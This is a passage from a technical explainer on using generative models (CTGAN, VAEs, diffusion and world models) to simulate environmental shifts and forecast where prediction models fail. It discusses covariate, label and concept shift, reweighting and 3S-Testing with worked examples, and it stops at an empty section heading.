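# Using generative models to simulate environmental change and find where a prediction model will fail

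## Why a held-out test misses changes in the environment

People usually use a prediction model in conditions slightly different from those it was trained in, such as after a hospital buys a new scanner or a warehouse changes its lamps. Generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, can make the images, records or video that the prediction model would receive after such a change, so engineers can test the prediction model before the change happens. Intuition is a poor substitute for this testing because people can easily misjudge which changes matter. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that grasped objects successfully in about 65% of attempts, but in only about 10% when its table was at a different height, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

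The *predictor* is the trained model being tested, whether it outputs a class, a number or a robot's next action. A predictor that chooses actions from sensor readings, like the grasping robot's, is a *policy*. The *generator* is the generative model that makes the altered test data. *Nominal conditions* are the conditions in which the developers trained the predictor and normally test it. A *shift* is a difference between the distribution of data under nominal conditions and the distribution where people use the predictor.

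### What a held-out score measures

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the field's standard test as "one simple trick" that involves splitting the data, training models on one part, and ranking them on the other. The second part, the held-out test set, guards against memorisation, since a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones. But both parts come from the same pool, usually by random draw. If the pool contains only daytime photographs, so does the test set, and the score doesn't measure how well the model works on photographs taken at night.

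In symbols, let P be the distribution of inputs X and labels Y in nominal conditions, and let ℓ be a loss, a number that grows with the size of a mistake. The held-out score estimates

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average loss of predictor f over P. In use, what counts is R_Q(f), the same average over some other distribution Q. A bigger test set sharpens the estimate of R_P and leaves R_Q as uncertain as before. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good held-out result as a contract about average performance on future data from P. Cross-validation, which rotates the part kept back, has the same limit.

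*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The retailer trained on people who first bought between January and September 2012 and used the predictor on people who first bought from October 2013 onward. In October 2012, between those two periods, it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion; no earlier offer had exceeded 20% off. The predictor ranked the later customers less accurately, as measured by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen customer who leaves a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who stays (0.5 is guessing). AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a model built from decision trees, so each lost over a fifth of its margin over guessing. More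 careful testing on the old customers would not have revealed this drop, and the retailer had no labels yet for anyone who had joined after the promotion, because the outcome takes a year to observe.

### Equal scores, different failures

A held-out test may also fail to identify the predictor that will do best after a shift, because a shift can hurt some predictors much more than others. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On the ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy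 on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

The researchers call this *underspecification*. Training can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, so that data can't be used to choose among them. How much the copies differ depends heavily on the change being tested. When the researchers brightened the images instead, the standard deviation across copies was only 0.3 points. A larger classifier, trained first on a far bigger image collection, was much more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points under altered contrast, compared with 0.09 on ordinary images.

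Underspecification is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helps predict cancer in that data, any predictor that scores as well as possible will use it. With underspecification, a sound predictor and an unsound one score the same, and the random seed used in training determines which one the developer gets.

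D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system meant for real use. They trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random initialisation, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small (287 images against 3,712), which would widen the spread, but a statistical test that accounted for the difference in size still favoured a real effect. Two of the versions gave nearly identical probabilities for their diagnoses on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera.

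*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, in medical imaging, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence than it looks if two runs of the same model can also differ significantly. A robustness test therefore has to use the exact copy that will be deployed, since results from other runs may not apply to it.

### Three kinds of shift

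"The data will change" is too vague to simulate. A standard way of sorting the possibilities, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out compactly, starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and asks which factor moves.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation from input to label, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

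In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the inputs typical of each label, P(X | Y), stay the same. The usual example is a disease that becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, a flag is right 90% of the time. If one in twenty is sick, a flag is right only about 32% of the time, even though the classifier still flags the same share of each group. Disease rates do differ between hospitals, sometimes drastically, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, and this mainly harms calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often the event occurs.

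*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y | X) itself. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the right word for the same drink depends on the region.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. The retailer's promotion brought in a different mix of customers, which is covariate shift, but it also changed how discounts related to customers leaving. Customers who received large full-price discounts by email were more likely to leave before the promotion and less likely to leave after it.

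The distinction matters for simulation because it determines whether an altered example can keep its original label. Someone who darkens a street photograph and keeps the label is assuming covariate shift, where the label is still true of the altered picture. Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong and can't be reused this way. The textbook gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures.

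### Real data, fixed corruptions and hand-built simulators

Testing on real data from the changed conditions is better than any simulation when such data can be collected, but the change must already exist somewhere, and the data need labels. The groups being compared must also be matched, or an apparent difference between two scanners may really be a difference between their patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) used a public collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays, but after setting aside training data and matching for age and pneumonia, it had only 910 real test images of women taken on one manufacturer's machines, 65 of them showing pneumonia. For rare diseases and brand-new scanners, there will be even fewer images, or none.

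Researchers have therefore long used formulas to corrupt ordinary test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-C. It contains 75 versions of the ImageNet validation images, made by applying 15 corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and altered brightness, at five levels of severity each. The images keep their original labels, and everyone can run the same test. But the summary score weights the 15 corruptions equally, and no street or clinic has that mix, so the score doesn't predict how well a model will do in any particular place.

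ImageNet-C is also dated. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the enormous image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions, and scores on the benchmark have levelled off. The paper's replacement benchmark uses six deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. These may well measure how a model handles unfamiliar images, but they are less relevant to deployment, where a classifier will rarely encounter mosaics.

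In medical imaging, developers routinely vary brightness and contrast at random during training, so a test that varies them again can overestimate robustness, as Stammel and colleagues warn. It is also unclear how much extra contrast, if any, would correspond to a different scanner.

The third option is a simulator that people build by hand, with a physics engine for how objects move and a graphics engine for how they look. Such a simulator has the advantage that it can vary properties a photograph doesn't show, such as an object's weight, but it is slow to make. Majumdar and colleagues say that setting up an accurate simulator for a camera-guided robot in a new environment may take months, and there is still a *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between behaviour in the simulator and behaviour in the world. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that added images from a game engine to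 the training data for a roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The test didn't reveal the problem because its images had the same texture.

### Generators and conditioning

A generator learns a model of the environment from data, which avoids most of the work of building one by hand. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes the variational autoencoder and the generative adversarial network as the two foundational families, and the diffusion model as the main method behind current systems.

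In a *variational autoencoder*, an encoder compresses an image or record into a short list of numbers called its latent code (strictly, a probability distribution over such codes), and a decoder rebuilds the original from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a simple standard distribution, so that a code drawn at random decodes into something plausible. The encoder is the useful part for testing predictors because it lets the tester start from a particular real case.

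A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks trained against each other. The first turns random numbers into data, and the second classifies data as real or generated. Training improves both, ideally until the second is no more accurate than random guessing.

A *diffusion model* is trained on real images to which noise has been gradually added, and it learns to predict what to remove. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this process, which forms the coarse structure before refining the detail, with older generators that map noise directly to data.

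A *world model* predicts the next observations from the current ones and the actions taken. The term names a job, and a diffusion model that generates video can do it. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as

p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l),

where x_t is the state or observation at time t, a the sequence of actions over the next H steps, and l an optional instruction in words. To test a policy, one closes the loop: the policy picks an action, the world model produces the camera image that should follow, the policy acts on that image, and so on to the end of the task. One such complete run, whether simulated or real, is a *rollout*. Hou and colleagues insist that plausible video is not enough. The predicted future has to change, and change correctly, when the action changes; a world model in which the cup always ends up in the gripper would make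 every policy look competent.

All of these can be *conditioned*. An unconditioned generator draws from p(x), so it can produce anything that resembles its training data. A conditioned one takes a further input c, such as a sentence, the name of a scanner, a robot's action or an existing image, and draws from p(x | c). A tester can therefore use it to request one stated change. For example, Majumdar and colleagues' image editor takes a real camera image and a written instruction, while Stammel and colleagues' variational autoencoder takes the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex. To learn what a given scanner's images look like, the autoencoder needed training images from that scanner, but it did not need their diagnoses.

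### Comparing simulated scores with real ones

Suppose someone has tested n models, or one model in n conditions, both in simulation and in reality. Let s_i be the simulated score of case i and a_i the actual one. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the miss,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |s_i − a_i|.

It is in the same units as the scores, and 0 is perfect. *Pearson correlation* measures how nearly the pairs lie on a straight line:

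r = Σ (s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √[Σ (s_i − s̄)² · Σ (a_i − ā)²],

with s̄ and ā the two averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and any upward-sloping line will do for a 1, including one far from the line where simulated and actual scores are equal.

*Rank correlation* depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the usual measure of *rank agreement*. Two versions are common. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks; for n cases without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd_i² / [n(n² − 1)], where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of case i. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of cases that the simulation puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

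These measures can disagree badly. Take four invented models and two invented simulations, one rosy and one jumbled:

| | Actual success rate | Rosy simulation | Jumbled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Model D | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
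| Spearman's ρ | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's τ | | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The rosy simulation ranks the models perfectly but gets every score wrong, by 30 percentage points on average. For choosing which model to buy, it correctly ranks A first, while the jumbled simulation ranks B first. But suppose a model must succeed at least 60% of the time before anyone switches it on. All four models meet that threshold in the rosy simulation, including one that actually fails about two times in three, while only A and B meet it in the jumbled simulation, which is correct. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that simulated scores can safely be used as forecasts. Stammel and colleagues make the same point about association and absolute agreement, and report both, though for the *change* in performance after a shift rather than the raw score.

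Some caution is also warranted because the numbers of models and trials are small. A simulation that ranked four models at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right. The "actual" score is also an estimate. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, 20 trials measure it with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a mean absolute error of 0.10 against such measurements could come mostly from noise in the real trials.

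## Choosing what changes and generating table data that shows it

Before generating any data, a tester has to decide which variables will get a new distribution and which relationships between variables will stay the same. Tables are a good place to start because every column has a name. A tester can use the age column to ask what happens if the patients are older, whereas no particular pixels in an X-ray hold the patient's age.

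### The moving columns and the fixed relation

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict cancer survival from age, a blood test, tumour stage and treatment, and expects its future patients to be older. Anyone testing the model on older patients must also decide what to do with the other columns, because they are related to age. If the tester adds ten years to everyone's age and changes nothing else, the table will contain eighty-year-olds with the tumours and treatments of seventy-year-olds. The tester can instead let the other columns vary with age as they did in the old data. That is usually more realistic, but it assumes that doctors will keep treating eighty-year-olds the way they do now.

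Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, give a formula for the second option. Their method, 3S-Testing (short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing"), treats the label as one more column. Write Z for a whole record, inputs and label together, c for the columns the tester moves, and c̄ for all the others. The shifted distribution is

p_s(Z) = p_s(Z_c) · p(Z_c̄ | Z_c),

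the new distribution of the chosen columns times the old conditional distribution of the rest. The tester supplies the first factor, from knowledge or guesswork, and s is its severity. The second factor comes from existing data.

Covariate shift and label shift are both special cases. If c contains all the inputs, the formula becomes p_s(X) p(Y | X), which is covariate shift. If c contains only the label, the formula becomes p_s(Y) p(X | Y), which is label shift.

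Changing the distribution of a single input, such as age, is a narrow kind of covariate shift. It assumes that the relation from inputs to label stays fixed, and that the other inputs depend on age as before. Adding tumour stage to c removes the assumption about how stage depends on age, but the tester then has to know the joint distribution of age and stage in the new population. Each further column likewise removes an assumption but requires more knowledge of that population. The method doesn't simulate concept shift, so a test built this way would have missed the change in how the online retailer's discounts related to customers leaving.

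Other choices of what changes and what stays fixed are possible. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose predictor for tables, simulates covariate shift by picking a random point μ in the space of inputs and giving each row the weight exp(−τ‖x − μ‖). Rows near μ count for more, and τ sets the severity of the shift. Because the weight depends only on the inputs, the relation from input to label stays the same. The paper also simulates "conditional shift" by picking a separate point for each class and keeping the class proportions fixed. In medical data, for example, sick patients would be as common as before, but the typical sick patient would look different. This is neither covariate shift nor label shift, so a tester who expected either would be testing for the wrong change.

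### Reweighting the records already collected

A tester doesn't always need a generator. If the test set already contains some of the people who are about to become common, the tester can count them more heavily. The weight of record i is

w_i = p_s(z_i,c) / p_0(z_i,c),

where z_i,c is the record's values in the moving columns and p_0 their old distribution. It is how common such a record will be, divided by how common it is now.

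Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, 50 of them over 75, and half of the target population is over 75. Over-75s go from 5% to 50% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. Everyone else goes from 95% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.526. Each group then has a total weight of 500.

Reweighting has a price in precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 50 people. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

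n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Here it is 1,000² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²), or about 190. To see what this does to an accuracy estimate, suppose that the predictor was right for 70% of the over-75s in the test set and 90% of the others:

| Over-75s in target population | Weight of each over-75 | Weight of each other person | Effective sample size | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
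| 5% (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 89% | 1.0 points |
| 25% | 5 | 0.789 | 543 | 85% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 10 | 0.526 | 190 | 80% | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 18 | 0.105 | 62 | 72% | 5.8 points |

The estimate gets worse as the shift gets larger, which is when the tester most needs it.

*Rejection sampling* uses the same weights to choose records, keeping each one with probability w_i divided by the largest weight. In the half-and-half example, all 50 over-75s stay and each younger person has about a 5% chance of staying, which leaves a table of about 100 people. The result is an ordinary table that any software can score. Van Breugel and colleagues use a version that keeps drawing from the full test set until the new table reaches a chosen size, so the same few people may appear in it many times.

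Neither technique can create a kind of person who is missing from the test set. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, require that any combination of values that occurs in the new population have some chance of occurring in the old one. Nobody can verify this fully, but a violation can sometimes be detected because no set of weights reproduces the new population's averages. The retailer's data might also have violated this condition. When Duan and colleagues plotted its customers in two dimensions, those from before and after the promotion occupied mostly separate regions, although such plots can exaggerate gaps.

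Even where the two populations overlap, a few very large weights can dominate the result. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes overlap weighting, which emphasises the people who could plausibly have come from either population. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then applies to the kinds of people found in both populations, not to all the new patients a hospital may want to know about.

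Reweighting can work without any individual records from the new population, which makes it a stronger alternative to generators than it may look. El-Hay and Yanover need only published averages, such as those in the table of patient characteristics that most medical papers include, ideally reported separately for patients with and without the outcome. Many sets of weights will usually reproduce those averages, so they choose the set closest to uniform. The weights have the form w_i ∝ exp(z_i · ν), where z_i lists person i's values for the published statistics and the algorithm fits the coefficient vector ν.

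El-Hay and Yanover tried this on British primary-care records of people with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. In one test, they trained predictors on patients over 34 and estimated how well the predictors would do on younger patients. The predictors did not use age as an input, and serious complications were less common in the younger group (7.3% against 16.1%). The estimates came close to the actual results. The researchers also simulated populations in which AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy from the previous section, fell by about 0.11 from the old population to the new one. Their estimates of the new value were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between inputs stayed much the same, but by 0.043 when the correlations changed a lot.

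The larger misses occur because published tables give averages for one variable at a time and rarely give correlations. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related weighting method, whose bias grew as an interaction between two variables contributed more to the shift. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) describes a larger trial of the original method by its own developers. They treated each of five large American data sources in turn as the only one with accessible records, and reported accurate estimates on every measure they tried.

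### Why 10,000 generated records can rest on 50 people

Suppose the tester now trains a generator on the same 1,000 people and requests 10,000 new records, half of them over 75. If the generator reproduces the accuracies above, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with 3.3 from reweighting. The smaller figure overstates the precision, because the generator learned about over-75s from the same 50 people. If those 50 happen to include too many easy cases, the generated records will too. The standard error of 0.4 points measures only how precisely 10,000 records estimate accuracy on the generator's own distribution. Generating a million records would reduce it almost to zero but would not bring the generator any closer to real over-75s.

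A generator adds no new information, but Van Breugel and colleagues argue that it can use the existing information better by learning patterns from the whole table. Suppose tumour stage and the blood test relate to survival in the same way at every age, except that older patients do somewhat worse throughout. A generator can learn the shared pattern from all 1,000 people and needs the 50 over-75s only to learn how much worse older patients do. Estimating that one offset from 50 people is much easier than estimating the whole pattern. Reweighting can't use the shared pattern in this way, because its estimate for over-75s comes from the over-75s alone.

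Borrowing can make the estimate worse if the pattern isn't shared. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a generator reduces the variance but may add bias. In the example, the accuracy for over-75s has a standard error of 6.5 points when estimated from the 50 real people. If a generator cuts this to 3 points but adds a bias of 2 points, the typical error is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, which is a clear improvement. With a bias of 8 points, the typical error would be 8.5 points, which is worse than using the 50 real people alone.

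In one experiment by van Breugel and colleagues, generated records gave a worse estimate of a predictor's accuracy than ordinary test data for the largest racial group, but a better one for a very small group. They used Adult, a public census table of 32,561 Americans, and tested a predictor made of decision trees that guesses who earns over $50,000 a year. In this variant, they trained the generator on the predictor's own training data. For the largest group, 86% of the table, estimates from the generated records differed from the true accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 for ordinary test data. For one of the two smallest groups, each about 1% of the table, the difference was 0.8 points with generated records and 6.5 with ordinary test data.

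A generator is most useful for groups that are rare in the test set but not almost absent from it. Van Breugel and colleagues advise against using one where real records are plentiful, because it adds work without improving accuracy. When they cut some groups to fewer than ten people, the estimates were still reasonably good, but the uncertainty intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. They recommend collecting more data in such cases.

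### 3S-Testing step by step

The first step is to train a generator on the held-out test set. The method doesn't need the predictor's training data, so an outside auditor who can only run the predictor could also use it. Van Breugel and colleagues chose CTGAN, a generative adversarial network designed for tables, which can produce records with a requested value in a chosen column. They tried several training settings and kept the one whose output was closest to real records by *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance that compares the averages of many functions over the real and generated records.

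The tester then picks the moving columns and a range of severities. For a numerical column, the simplest choice is to slide the whole distribution along, p_s(z) = p_0(z − s), so that s = 10 makes the population ten years older. For a yes/no column, the researchers shift the log-odds:

logit p_s = logit p_0 − s, where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)].

If 20% of people are self-employed, s = −1 raises the share to about 40%. Because s shifts the log-odds, no value of s can push a share below 0% or above 100%. For a column with several categories, the method changes one category's share at a time and rescales the others.

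For each severity s, the tester draws values for the columns chosen to change from the new distribution, has the generator fill in the rest of each record, and runs the predictor on the result. Plotting accuracy against s gives a sensitivity curve. On the Adult table, accuracy fell as the population became older, better educated or more often married, but stayed roughly level as the share of self-employed people rose. A company could publish these curves with a predictor so that buyers could look up its accuracy for a population like their own.

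The generator also fills in the label. If it gives a record the wrong label, a correct prediction will be counted as an error, and the score doesn't show whether the generator or the predictor was wrong.

If the tester knows something about the new population, even just the average age and its spread, that information replaces the guess in the second step. If the tester has records with a few of the columns, such as age and sex, the values can come directly from those records, and the generator again fills in the other columns.

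To put an interval around the estimate, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators that differ only in their random starting values. Each of the K generators produces its own test set, which gives K accuracies A_1, …, A_K. The estimate is their mean, μ, and the spread is

σ² = Σ (A_k − μ)² / (K − 1),

with an interval of μ ± 2σ. If five generators give accuracies of 0.71, 0.74, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73, the mean is 0.72, σ is 0.02, and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.76.

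In tests over 20 random splits of the data, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower and contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real test set. The tests covered small groups under nominal conditions, so they don't establish that the intervals are reliable after a shift. All the generators are trained on the same records and use the same fixed relation. If the 50 over-75s are unusual, or the relation has changed, the generators' results can be similar and all wrong. Training one generator took between 1.5 and 38 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on the table, and total training time grows in proportion to K.

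The researchers first tested the method on invented shifts in five tables, moving one column at a time by anything up to its full range. No real population matched these shifts, so they made the "true" answer by rejection sampling from a much larger set of real records. They compared 3S-Testing with two techniques that use only the original test set: rejection sampling, and sliding the values in the real records directly. The average misses, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

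| Table | 3S-Testing | Sliding real values | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support (seriously ill patients) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank (finance) | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug (drug use) | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER (prostate cancer) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The generator did better on every table, except for large downward shifts on the cancer table, where sliding the real values did better (2.6 points against 5.5). But the true answers followed the formula by construction, because rejection sampling doesn't change the fixed relation. The experiment therefore shows that the generator can carry out an assumed shift accurately, but it can't show that real populations change that way.

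### From American patients to British ones

For that, van Breugel and colleagues needed a shift that nobody had designed. They used two sets of prostate cancer records with the same columns, one from the American SEER programme and one from Prostate Cancer UK. They trained the generator and several kinds of predictor of death on the American patients. From the British data they took only the values of up to four columns (age, treatment, tumour stage and PSA, a blood marker for the disease), and the generator filled in the other columns. They then compared each predictor's estimated accuracy with its real accuracy on the British patients.

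Three of the rival methods had access to every input for the British patients, but not to the outcomes. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of American cases above it equals the predictor's accuracy on those cases. The share of British cases above the same threshold is its forecast of accuracy there. Difference of confidences (DOC) forecasts the drop in accuracy from the drop in average confidence. The third method uses importance reweighting. The errors below are differences in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

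| Method | British data used | Mean error | AdaBoost | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3S-Testing | Some inputs | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| American test set, unchanged | None | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.346 |
| Rejection sampling | Some inputs | 0.180 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.373 |
| ATC | All inputs | 0.249 | 0.253 | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| Importance reweighting | All inputs | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.126 | 0.268 |
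| DOC | All inputs | 0.201 | 0.207 | 0.116 | 0.223 |

An average miss of 2.3 percentage points is remarkably small when the ordinary test set misses by 26. 3S-Testing also ranked the predictors in their true order for Britain, which the baselines did not. Rejection sampling did better for AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors, and nearly as well for the neural network, but it was off by 37 points for the random forest. (The printed means for the rival methods are slightly higher than the average of the seven predictors listed in the paper, perhaps because they include an eighth. The order of the methods is the same either way.)

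Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the three methods with more data did badly because they depend on a predictor's output probabilities, which are less suitable in the non-neural predictors commonly used for table data. This can explain only part of their poor performance, since those methods were also off by 12 to 14 points for the neural network.

The experiment was easier than a real forecast in some ways. In the full American data, 94% of patients survived, but the researchers cut both datasets so that deaths and survivals were equal, leaving 20,000 Americans and 2,000 Britons. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, which would otherwise have been part of the shift. The accuracies therefore describe an artificial half-and-half population, not the patients a British clinic would see. The researchers also used a single generator here, so the result lacks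 the ensemble's interval.

The estimate depended heavily on which columns were taken from the British data. With age alone it was poor, because British and American patients of the same age differ in other ways. Van Breugel and colleagues count this as a failure of the method. The estimate improved as they added PSA, treatment and stage, but they could see this only because they had the British outcomes. A hospital without outcomes would get different estimates from one column and from four, with no direct way to tell how many columns were enough.

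They repeated the experiment with Covid-19 patients in Brazil, training on the south and forecasting for the north. 3S-Testing's mean error was 0.045, against 0.226 for the unchanged southern test set and 0.142 for rejection sampling. Despite this low average, its forecast for the neural network was off by 17.8 percentage points, compared with only 3.3 for ATC.

### Later checks and newer generators

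These results date from 2023. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), a paper on fairness testing, describes synthetic test data as a promising way to study small groups and shifts. Apparently, though, nobody has published an independent replication of the American-to-British experiment, which is difficult to repeat because the British records are private.

The closest outside check tests only the generator. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, trained eight kinds of predictor on each of three public tables and estimated their error rates from plain CTGAN records, with no shift. They trained the generator on the large real dataset that supplied the true error rates, which should have made the estimates more accurate. On the Adult table, the estimates were within 3 percentage points of the true rates. On a table of loan applicants, they were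 2 to 8 points too high. On a table of bank customers, the true error rates were between 9% and 12%, but the estimates were between 18% and 24%. A generator that sometimes attaches the wrong label would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause.

If a generator can double the apparent error rate with no shift, a tester could mistake its flaws for the effect of a shift. The tester can check for this by first running the whole procedure at zero severity and comparing the resulting error rate with the one on the real test set. Close agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy at higher severities, but a large gap is a good reason to stop.

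Hoang Thanh and colleagues also found that the choice of generator matters. For three predictors on the bank-customer table, TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, missed by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and Copula GAN missed by about 9. CTGAN missed by 1 to 5 points in this comparison, but by 8 to 11 for the same predictors in the main experiment, which used different training settings. Van Breugel and colleagues had found that TVAE did worse than CTGAN on the Adult table. TVAE missed by 24 to 38 points across the five racial groups, while CTGAN missed by 3 points or less for four of them and by nearly 18 for the fifth. A generator's good result on one table is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

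Hoang Thanh and colleagues' own remedy needs a small set of real labelled records. Around each real record, it selects generated records on which the predictor does badly, with a penalty if the predictor's loss on them differs much from its loss on the real record. The selected records give a lower bound on the true error rate, and on the three real tables this bound was never more than 4.5 points below the true rate. A predictor can be rejected if the bound is too high, but a low bound doesn't justify approving it, because the true error may be higher.

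Newer generators may help, such as the language models and diffusion models for tables that *Synth-MIA* (2025) lists alongside the older adversarial networks and autoencoders. According to *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026), diffusion models such as TabDDPM reproduce more of the variety in a table than CTGAN does. The same paper warns that close resemblance to the old data is the wrong target when the environment changes, because a faithful generator also reproduces the old data's accidental correlations. The paper is about generating training data, but its warning also applies to 3S-Testing, because the fixed factor in the formula contains every such correlation.

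The usual quality checks can also miss the errors that matter most. They often compare columns one at a time, for example by testing whether generated ages are distributed like real ages. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) built three generators with identical input distributions. The first drew each label from the correct relation to the inputs. The second drew each label using the inputs of a different random row, so the labels had the right overall frequency but no connection to the rest of the record. The third reversed the relation in only a tenth of cases. Single-column checks passed both generators with broken labels, while a statistic designed to compare the relation from input to label caught both. 3S-Testing depends on that relation, so testers who use it need the second kind of check.

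No check on the old data can confirm a forecast for the new population, though. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes this problem as circular, because people turn to synthetic data when they lack a representative sample of the target population, and without one they can't tell whether the synthetic data worked. Even a small labelled sample from that population helps. With 100 records and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a 26-point miss like the one on the American test set but too large to confirm a 2-point miss.

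With a larger labelled sample, the tester can also find out why a forecast was wrong. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and rebuilds it, on records of the patients for whom a predictor was developed. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar patients' records less accurately, so its error measures how unusual each new patient is. They score the predictor separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. If it fails only on the unfamiliar ones, the change in the patient mix is the likely cause. If it also fails on familiar ones, the predictor may have been overfitted to its original data, or the relation that the simulation held fixed may have changed. They applied this method to Dutch records of deaths after heart-valve replacement. In several cases the overall score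 was poor although the predictor performed normally on some groups of patients, and in others the overall score was acceptable despite a serious weakness in particular groups.

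## Changing images by degrees and checking that nothing else changed

A photograph has no single variable for snow, as a table might. Adding snow around a dog means changing many thousands of pixels together, and the image file doesn't record which pixels belong to the dog. A tester can instead ask a text-to-image generator for "a dog in the snow", and it will usually produce the snow without difficulty. But the prompt doesn't specify the breed, the pose, the camera angle or anything else, so the generator fills in those details according to its training data.

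### Changes requested in words

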